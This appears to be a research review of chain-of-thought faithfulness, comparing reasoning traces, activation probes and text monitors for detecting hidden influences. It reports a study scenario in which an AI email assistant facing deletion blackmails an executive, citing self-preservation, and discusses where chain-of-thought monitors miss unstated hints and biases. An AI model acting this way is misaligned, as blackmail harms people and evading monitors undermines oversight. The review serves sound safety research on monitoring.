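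These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. A second procedure, which accepted certain keywords as sufficient and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% for the same traces. For hints that cited a professor, it gave 97.3%, while the main judge gave 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier figure, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. Success on hints may not carry over to other questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only two on ordinary benchmark questions.

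Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ mentions the hint. If $c$ of $n$ sampled traces mention it, this is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

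For one small model and hints that cited a professor, the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% at $k = 16$. Zaman and Srivastava take this rise as a sign that the traces are incomplete. However, the chance must rise with $k$ whenever a model mentions the hint in some traces but not all. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 89%. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but it doesn't explain why the model usually leaves it out.

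Their other experiment is more convincing. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, and let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces the model writes for them. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the hint's effect has two parts:

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.10 without the hint, 0.30 with the hint and the old trace, and 0.45 with the plain question and the new trace. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for traces that didn't mention the professor, in all three models on all three datasets. A trace can therefore help cause an answer without mentioning what influenced the trace toward that answer.

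### Cutting and editing the trace

One can test whether an answer depends on the trace by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed several versions of this test using a model with 175 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they cut the trace off after each sentence, asked the model for an answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full trace.

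The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning traces. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On a test of logical reasoning, the trace raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet algebra was the only task where the answers depended more on the trace. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the model wasn't benefiting only from extra computation.

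*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) combines the results of all possible cuts into one number:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the model's answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens in the trace, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. A score of 0 means the trace made no difference at any point.

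Often only part of a trace affects the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that changing numbers in a trace does much more damage before the model has settled on an answer than afterwards. Later steps often include apparent rechecks, which have little or no influence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut the traces of eight models on seven benchmarks and found that late steps were padding on tasks with simple answers, but that cutting them could remove real computation on tasks that require a lot of it.

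Editing a trace can also give misleading results if the trace states the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models favor an explicit answer in the text even over their own correct computation. Changing "so the answer is 12" to "so the answer is 15" may therefore show only that the model copies the last number it reads. This copying could also inflate the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured, if some of their traces stated the hinted answer.

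### Resampling from a sentence

Cutting a reasoning trace short and forcing an answer shows what the model would answer at that point, but not what its reasoning would have led to. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first considers 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 110 rather than 0110. In sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19. Forcing an answer right after this sentence doesn't show how important the sentence is, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

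Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning 100 times with a sentence $S$ in place, and 100 times from just before it. From the second group they keep only the runs in which the new sentence $T$ differs in meaning from $S$. The importance of $S$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ instead of } S)\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if both groups of runs have the same distribution of answers. In 20 traces for ten mathematics problems, sentences that expressed a plan or doubt were more important than calculations. Forced answers had given the opposite impression, probably because many calculations follow almost automatically from an earlier plan.

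A model may also repeat an idea after a researcher has removed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the trace. They used a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to delete it and is having an affair. Some traces that ended in blackmail contained statements about self-preservation. Removing these statements hardly changed what the models did, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The stated wish to survive was therefore probably not the main reason for the blackmail.

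Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect in this scenario, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself worked much better. Editing tests can therefore miss an idea that matters, because the sentence expressing it may have little effect if it doesn't fit the surrounding text.

Macar and colleagues also took 40 traces in which a hint had led to the wrong answer without being mentioned. They removed the hint from the question and inserted longer and longer portions of the trace after it. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually. They conclude that a hint nudges many small decisions instead of causing one wrong step. However, the selected traces all ended in the hinted answer, so they would make that answer more likely whatever had caused them. A comparison across all the traces is better evidence that the hint changed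 the reasoning. In that comparison, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint.

### Ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces in prompts without hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which exactly one answer should be "yes". For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, and in one trace it compared the hemispheres the two places are in. When they swapped the places, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those traces, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

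The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. Across 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

These rates aren't comparable with the much higher rates from hint tests, because Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs of questions, while hint tests divide only by the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the inconsistencies could also arise because swapping the places changes which facts the model recalls, in which case each trace could accurately record what the model recalled. As evidence against this explanation, they found that the biases can be partly decoded from activations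 before the trace begins.

### Tasks that need written steps

Many of these failures occurred on questions that the models could have answered without writing a reasoning trace. A model that needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer has less opportunity to omit it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out their reasoning. Among 21,272 traces with such clues, METR found three that were plausibly unfaithful.

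Under METR's relaxed definition, a trace was faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a trace that shows the calculation of 23 passes even if the model claims it saw the numbers in a dream. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

The relaxed definition may be enough for monitoring. In METR's tests, a text monitor that saw the problem and the trace, but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used the clue, with false alarms in 3.8% of the others. It still detected about 99% when the clues were simple enough to use without written steps. But METR had prompted the models to use the clues, and the cases without clues came from problems the models could sometimes solve. The monitor could therefore look for signs of a genuine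 solution, which would help less if the model could have reached the answer with or without the clue.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found failures on a task that does require a trace. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions, given 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and compared the probability of the correct diagnosis with the fact ($p_1$) and without it ($p_0$):

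$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}, \qquad M = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

$R$ is the minimum share of correct diagnoses that the fact influenced, $\pi$ is the share of traces for those diagnoses that use the fact, and $M$ is the monitorability score. If the probability of a correct diagnosis falls from 0.50 to 0.40 without the fact, $R$ is 0.2, and if 1% of the traces use the fact, $M$ is 0.05.

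The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses on average, and the entry "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Both had scores close to 0, although the model had less than a 1% chance of giving these diagnoses without a trace. The facts acted mostly before the model had settled on an answer. When the researchers added them only at that point, the effect was about 7% of the total for sex and 14% for the other entry.

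Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace can be used to monitor a property when the model has to work on that property for enough consecutive steps. This would explain both results, because solving a puzzle takes several written steps, while a patient's sex can slightly bias many steps about something else. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly, and none of their models had more than 31 billion parameters. For now, traces seem much better at revealing reasoning that takes several steps than small biases.

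### From one trace to many

A single trace is a local explanation, and it doesn't even cover everything the model might do with one prompt, because sampling again can produce different reasoning. To get a global summary, researchers can code many traces for a strategy $s$ and estimate how often it occurs:

$$\text{frequency}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[P(\text{a trace for } x \text{ contains } s)\big]$$

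In the mathematics traces of Bogdan and colleagues, 33% of sentences were calculations, 16% were plans and 14% expressed or dealt with uncertainty. Arcuschin and colleagues classified their unfaithful pairs and found that models often changed the facts or the standard of comparison. These results describe what a model tends to write, but a common type of sentence may have no effect on the answer.

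Macar and colleagues addressed this problem in a study of how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview applicants for an IT job. They generated 500 traces for each version of eight résumés, grouped similar sentences, and used resampling to measure how each group changed the probability of an interview. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified lowered it strongly, and in some cases so did sentences about unrelated strengths, such as speaking two languages. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

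The researchers also varied the applicants' names to suggest a Black woman or a white man. Race and gender almost never come up in such traces, but the two groups' traces contained different kinds of sentences. These differences statistically accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions on average, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Comparing many traces can therefore reveal the effects of a bias that isn't stated in any of them. But the researchers found this bias only because they already suspected it and had varied the names. They also selected prompts on which the model's decisions varied, so the figures don't describe its hiring decisions in general.

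Researchers have to choose which property to look for before they train a probe. Someone worried about discrimination might train one to detect race or gender, but it would not show them that the model penalises applicants for being bilingual. Reasoning traces can suggest reasons like this that nobody thought to look for. Probes, however, can detect information that the model never writes down. A reason found in traces is only a hypothesis, which a researcher could test in this case by deleting the line about languages from the résumés.

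## Probes and reasoning traces tested on the same runs

Several research groups have applied a probe and a text monitor to the same reasoning traces, which shows when one detects something the other misses. Most of these experiments measure how early in a trace the model's answer becomes predictable.

### Predicting the answer from an unfinished trace

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. The researchers cut off each reasoning trace at many points and tried to predict which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct.

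They did this in three ways. The first was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and which read the activations up to the cut. The researchers trained the probe on MMLU-Redux traces of random lengths and applied it unchanged to GPQA-Diamond. The second was forced answering, in which they ended the model's reasoning at the cut and made the model choose an option immediately. The third was a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the question and the partial trace. They told it to infer the model's preference only from the text, not to solve the question itself, and to answer "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

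On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while that probability hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

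To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy $A(t)$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end. They then compared the slopes of the curves in 20 equal segments:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\frac{1}{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20}\big(A'_{\text{probe}}(t_b) - A'_{\text{monitor}}(t_b)\big)\right|$$

The average slope of a curve is roughly its total rise. If the probe's accuracy rises from 75% to 97% and the monitor's from 31% to 95%, their average slopes are about 0.22 and 0.64, a gap of 0.42. The same calculation works for forced answers.

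| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning text lagged behind the probe on easy questions and kept pace with it on hard ones. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond is still about half of its gap on MMLU-Redux. The probe was not trained on GPQA-Diamond, so it could have missed an early signal there, but forced answers, which need no training, gave almost the same result.

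The gap compares how fast the probe and the monitor improve, so it can be near 0 even if the probe predicts better throughout. For example, if the probe stayed 20 percentage points ahead from start to finish, the gap would be 0. On GPQA-Diamond the probe did stay somewhat ahead.

The large gap on MMLU-Redux also depends on the instructions given to the monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When DeepSeek-R1 is forced to answer at the very start, it answers without any reasoning, and it can answer most of these questions that way. Gemini 2.5 Flash could probably have answered many of them too and used its own answers to guess DeepSeek-R1's, but its instructions forbade this. The experiment therefore measures how early a preference appears in the text, not how well a knowledgeable reader could predict the answer.

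Difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the difference between probe and monitor on MMLU-Redux was smaller in the first half of the trace. This fits the explanation that these models need their traces for questions that the full model can answer from memory.

### Single tokens and whole traces

An ordinary linear probe, which reads the activation at a single token, failed at this task. Its accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, averaged over all positions, was 31.85%, compared with 87.98% for the attention probe and about 28% for guessing. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer encoded at every token.

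In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether seven reasoning models would give a harmful response. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 72.0%, while probes that took the maximum of each feature across all tokens reached 92.5%. The output of the last-token probes changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A negative result from a single token in the middle of a trace is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

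An attention probe combines activations from different tokens and can keep using one from early in the text, so its confidence at step 50 doesn't show that the model still encodes the answer at that step. In DeepSeek-R1, the probes already did better than chance while the model was processing the question.

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels to check that their probes weren't learning the task themselves. It scored 28.24%, about the same as guessing. But this control is much weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control task, on which a flexible probe could succeed by memorising. The random label for a new question can't be predicted from the labels for other questions, so even a probe that memorised every training label would have scored at chance.

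### Backtracking

If much of a trace is performative, its expressions of doubt might be too. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They compared traces in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout with all other traces.

On MMLU-Redux, 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces met this condition. They had 20 marked steps per 1,000, compared with 45 in the other traces. Backtracking alone had a rate of 1 per 1,000 in these traces and 3 in the others. GPT-OSS had 53 marked steps per 1,000 in its confident traces and 96 in the others. The claim in the paper's abstract that such steps appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence is too strong, because the overall rates differ by a factor of about two.

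The difference may also come from the questions. Hard questions probably make the probe less confident and the model more likely to reconsider, even if no single "Wait" corresponds to a change in the model's preferred answer. The researchers therefore checked whether marked steps occurred near changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after such a change. This wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond, and the results varied considerably with the window size and the threshold.

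The probe and the text can still match well in individual traces. In a question about Python, the probe's answer and the text's answer changed at about the same point, when a difference between Python 2 and 3 came up in the reasoning. But the overall results support only a claim about whole traces, that the probe tends to be less certain in traces that express more doubt.

### Recovering an unmentioned hint

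In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to look for hints that a trace doesn't mention. They gave three models (four to eight billion parameters) multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. For two of the three kinds of hint, they excluded traces that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They then trained probes to identify the hinted option from the activation at a single token.

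In one example, Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions after reading a hint that an expert favoured a certain option. At layer 20, the probe identified this option 99% of the time at the start of the trace. The probe's accuracy fell to near chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

The hint is in the prompt, so it isn't surprising that a probe can decode it. The low accuracy in the middle doesn't show that the model has lost the hint, since attention can retrieve it from the prompt at any time. After the rise at the end, accuracy was high even when the model didn't follow the hint. The probe therefore shows that the model encodes the hint, but not that the hint affected the answer.

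A second experiment addressed that question by using new probes to predict whether a model that chose the hinted option would have chosen it without the hint. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than a text monitor, GPT-5-nano, which was given the whole trace and an explanation of how the hint worked. Probes applied to the model's activations before it had written anything did about as well as the monitor. Mirtaheri and Belkin conclude that activations are a more reliable source than text.

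This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor was a small model given none. A monitor that can solve the questions also has a shortcut. If the model being monitored usually answers correctly, a hint that changes its answer usually points to a wrong option, so a wrong answer that matches the hint is often a sign that the hint changed it. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues ran into this problem when designing a similar test, in which text monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96 as long as hints could point to wrong answers. A stronger monitor might therefore have matched Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes.

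### Nine tasks where reading the trace is not enough

Ivanova and colleagues built their test as part of a collection of nine tasks on which GPT-5.2 does poorly as a text monitor. One task is to predict whether a model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Others are to determine whether a user's opinion changed the model's judgement, whether an answer is unusual for that model, or how undecided the model is partway through a trace.

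Many of the labels come from repeated sampling. For example, a partial trace counts as about to end only if at least 45 of 50 continuations stop soon afterwards. The researchers also tested every method on material unlike its training data, such as sarcasm for methods trained on moral dilemmas.

They compared GPT-5.2 with three kinds of probe and with a classifier that sees only how often each word occurs in the trace. For the seven tasks with yes-or-no labels, the score is

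$$\text{score} = \text{share of positives detected} \times \text{share of negatives detected}$$

Random guessing scores 0.25, and a method that always answers "yes" scores 0.

On six of the nine tasks, the best of the other methods beat the best version of GPT-5.2. On the task of shortening a trace, the other methods were mostly based on attention weights, because probes and word counts don't apply there. The difference was especially large for predicting when the reasoning would end. All the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 when trained on other kinds of problems. In that condition, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" for at least 93% of the partial traces, although only half were about to end. The test set had only 58 partial traces, but the difference is too large for this to matter much.

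On other tasks, the ranking of the methods depended on the test data. In the task with hints, the prompt mentioned a Stanford professor's answer, and the methods had to detect whether that answer had influenced the model.

| Method | Questions similar to the training data | Everyday physical problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

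The physical problems came from only 20 questions, so the attention probe's lead on them is uncertain. GPT-5.2 did better than most other methods at recognising whether a trace was unusually long for its prompt, perhaps because it can estimate how much reasoning a question needs. Almost every method was close to chance at recognising unusual answers on new material.

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a 2026 conference paper on the same nine tasks, also tests human reviewers and a language-model agent with interpretability tools. The human reviewers and the optimised text monitors often did no better than chance. Classifiers, the agent and text monitors each did best on some tasks.

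### Labelled data or access to activations

The word-frequency classifier has no access to activations, yet it was one of the two best methods on average when the test material was new. It too did far better than GPT-5.2 at predicting the end of the reasoning. The text therefore contained a useful signal that GPT-5.2 missed, so the result on six of nine tasks doesn't show that activations contain information missing from the text.

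The trained methods had up to 46,160 labelled examples for that task, while GPT-5.2 had a handful or none. Ivanova and colleagues point out this advantage and don't claim that probes are better than language models at monitoring traces. Part of the difference can also come from the cutoff a method uses to decide between "yes" and "no". In one task, Gemma 3 27B could delete itself with a command after repeated criticism, and the methods had to predict whether it would. Linear probes scored much higher than GPT-5.2 but had a similar AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff.

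Training a text classifier on the same labels as the probe can separate the effect of the labels from the effect of internal access. The task of predicting how undecided a model is allows this comparison. Ivanova and colleagues made the model answer after each sentence and calculated the entropy of the four options, which is 0 if one option has all the probability and about 1.39 if all four are equally likely. On familiar material, an attention probe explained 42% of the variation in entropy, compared with 15% for word frequencies and 25% for GPT-5.2 without examples, which is some evidence that activations helped. On new material, all the methods did worse than predicting the average.

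*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used the same control on mathematics problems. A linear probe applied to the first step of a trace predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.79, while a word-frequency classifier reached 0.59. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong answers and 4.87 for correct ones. The researchers conclude that the models detect their errors internally but conceal them.

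The conclusion goes beyond the evidence. By the first step the model has read the problem, so the activation given to the probe can contain information about how hard the problem is, whereas the classifier saw only the words of the step. Yuan and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by comparing correct and wrong traces for the same problem. The average probe score was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for correct ones in Qwen2.5-3B, but 0.50 and 0.45 in Qwen2.5-14B. They made this comparison with probes on complete traces, so the first-step probe may still mostly detect hard problems.

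Counting words is also a crude way to read a text because it ignores word order. A fairer comparison would be to train a language model to predict the same labels from the problem and the partial trace. If a probe still did better, its advantage would be much harder to attribute to labelled data or to a weak method of reading the text.

### Before and after the trace

The meaning of a probe's score depends heavily on where in the text the probe reads the activations. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to join in. Before the model began its reasoning trace, a linear probe predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added little or nothing. After the trace, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

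One explanation is that the model makes its decision while it reasons. Another is that the model has written down what it intends to do by the end of the trace, and the probe detects that text. Mendi and Bent found evidence of the second effect in a related test of whether probes could identify the model's reason for speaking, such as correcting a false statement. At the end of the trace, the probes agreed more with the reason the model had written than with the actual reason to intervene. This agreement largely disappeared when the probes were applied before the trace. A probe applied at the end of the trace therefore can't confirm that a written explanation is faithful by agreeing with it.

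The low score before the trace is more informative because the method did detect an early decision in a second model. Mendi and Bent trained a version of Qwen3-8B to decide immediately, without reasoning. At the same position in the prompt, a probe predicted this model's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. The original model had probably not decided by that point, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

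The same problem affects Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes at the end of the trace, but it doesn't explain why they outperformed GPT-5-nano, which read the same text. If the probes relied on what the model had written, their advantage would have to come from training on labelled data or making better use of the text. A classifier trained on the text with the same labels could test this.

A probe applied before the reasoning trace is written needs a different control, because its accuracy may come from information in the question. A classifier trained on the question alone, like Mendi and Bent's, shows how much of the accuracy that information could explain. Boppana and colleagues didn't include one, so it is unclear how much of their probe's early accuracy on MMLU-Redux a reader could match by knowing which option is correct.

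### A likely answer or a settled one

Suppose a probe predicts option B with 90% confidence before the reasoning trace begins, and such predictions are right 90% of the time. The model may already have selected B, or its answer may still depend on the reasoning, which usually leads to B for this question. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two possible answers each. Linear probes applied just before the reasoning trace predicted the final answer almost perfectly on the anachronism-spotting task, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. On logical deduction, where most of the models gained more from reasoning, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

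The researchers also took traces that had led to correct answers and replaced them with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need their reasoning. But when the replacement was a trace with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, which were the answers the probes could predict best. This suggests that when probes can reliably decode an answer early, the model will give that answer if nothing interferes, but can still be led to change it.

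Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed answers more often than steering equally far in random directions. They interpret the direction as a cause of the answer that is already present before the reasoning. However, they steered at every generated token, including those of the final answer, so steering may only have made one answer more likely at the end. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would distinguish the two explanations. In the one reasoning model they tested, steering rarely changed the answer.

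Forced answers are open to a similar objection. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, define the commitment point of a trace as the first step after which a forced answer is correct:

$$c = \min\{t : \text{forced answer after step } t = \text{correct answer}\}$$

They count everything after this step as performative. But a model still guessing among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. If its guesses at three successive steps were independent, the chance of at least one correct answer would be $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$. Requiring the forced answer to stay the same at all later steps would exclude most lucky guesses.

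Parekh and Goyal distinguish text written after the answer is available from text that has no effect on the answer. A valid proof, for example, can repeat steps after its result is clear. They also show that readers can see some of what their probe detects. They trained models to avoid traces that a probe classified as performative. A language-model judge that saw only the text then rated the traces of ordinarily trained models as more padded in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the task.

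Activation patching can test more directly whether the answer depends on the trace. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) used it to score this dependence on a scale where 0 means none. Many question-answering items scored close to 0, while some logic problems reached 0.56. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models work out their answers to multi-step arithmetic problems during the trace. Both results fit the difference between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond.

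Experiments that change the trace also need a control, because a changed decision doesn't prove that the model relied on its reasoning. When Mendi and Bent cut their model's traces short, many of its decisions changed. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so much of the effect came from disturbing the format of the trace. Keeping the first half of the real trace brought the decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, so the content of the reasoning had a modest effect of its own.

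## Which explanations help predict a model's behaviour

A probe score, a list of word scores, a circuit and a written reason are too different to compare directly. But a person can use any of them to guess what the model will do on a new input, and then check the guess. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs on new inputs. For an explanation $e$ of a model $f$, the gain is

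$$\text{gain}(e) = P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(\hat{y}_e(x) = f(x)\big) - P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(\hat{y}_0(x) = f(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_e(x)$ is the predictor's guess with the explanation and $\hat{y}_0(x)$ its guess without it. The predictor can be a person or another language model. The gain measures local understanding if $\mathcal{D}$ contains only near variants of one review, and global understanding if $\mathcal{D}$ covers film reviews in general.

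Suppose someone knows that a model labelled the review "The film was not good" as negative, and guesses how it will label 100 others. Without an explanation, 70 guesses are right. After learning that the model treats any "not" as a sign of a negative review, the same person gets 79 right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain of nine by the 30 guesses that were wrong without the explanation, which gives 30%.

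An unfaithful explanation can pass such a test, and an accurate circuit could fail it because it is too complicated for anyone to apply to a new review. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning help with a user's goal, as a separate quality.

### Models with planted rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation methods on models in which the researchers had planted decision rules. They fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions about inputs with ten fields. The questions were whether to buy a car (given its brand, colour, price and so on), whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violated a policy.

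Each copy was trained to follow a different random decision tree that used one to four of the ten fields. For example, a copy might report a policy violation if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The researchers kept only the copies that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation inputs.

A third of the models also learned to give their true rule as the reason for each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason based on fields the rule didn't use, such as the user's trust score. The rest learned only to answer. Zhong and colleagues varied the explanations because a tool can look useful when simply asking the model would have worked just as well. They prove that for the best possible predictor,

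$$\text{gain from a tool} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $I$ is the information, in nats, that the tool's output $W$ adds about the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$, when the predictor already has the earlier answers $D$ and the model's own explanation $V$. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most ten percentage points. If the explanation already gives the complete rule, the tool can add no information.

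For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs, the model's answers to them, and one tool's output on the same inputs. It used these to write a decision rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models per column.

| Information besides the ten answers | Models with no explanation | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
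|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a form of token attribution that changes the backward pass used to compute gradients. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which tokens the model would predict from there.

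When the models gave faithful explanations, asking them worked best, but when their explanations were misleading, asking was worse than having no extra information. Only the two gradient-based methods helped in all three groups.

A simple baseline generates random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and has them vote on each new input. It uses no language model and no information from inside the network, but it correctly assumes that the rule is a decision tree. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanations, within a point of plain gradients, and did slightly better than gradients in the other two groups. For models with misleading explanations, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. Knowing that the rule was a decision tree therefore helped about as much as seeing the gradients.

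### Fields and rules

The gradient-based methods were much better at showing which fields mattered than at revealing the full rule. Zhong and colleagues compared the fields in each agent's proposed rule with those in the true rule, using the F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra fields. For models without explanations, the score was 78.4% with relevance patching and 61.6% with no tool, a far larger difference than in the predictions.

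The contrast was sharpest for rules with four fields. Relevance patching raised the field score from 34.0% to 56.7%, but predictions improved only from 57.2% to 60.8%. These rules are trees with 15 branching points, and knowing which fields a rule uses doesn't show how they combine or where the thresholds are.

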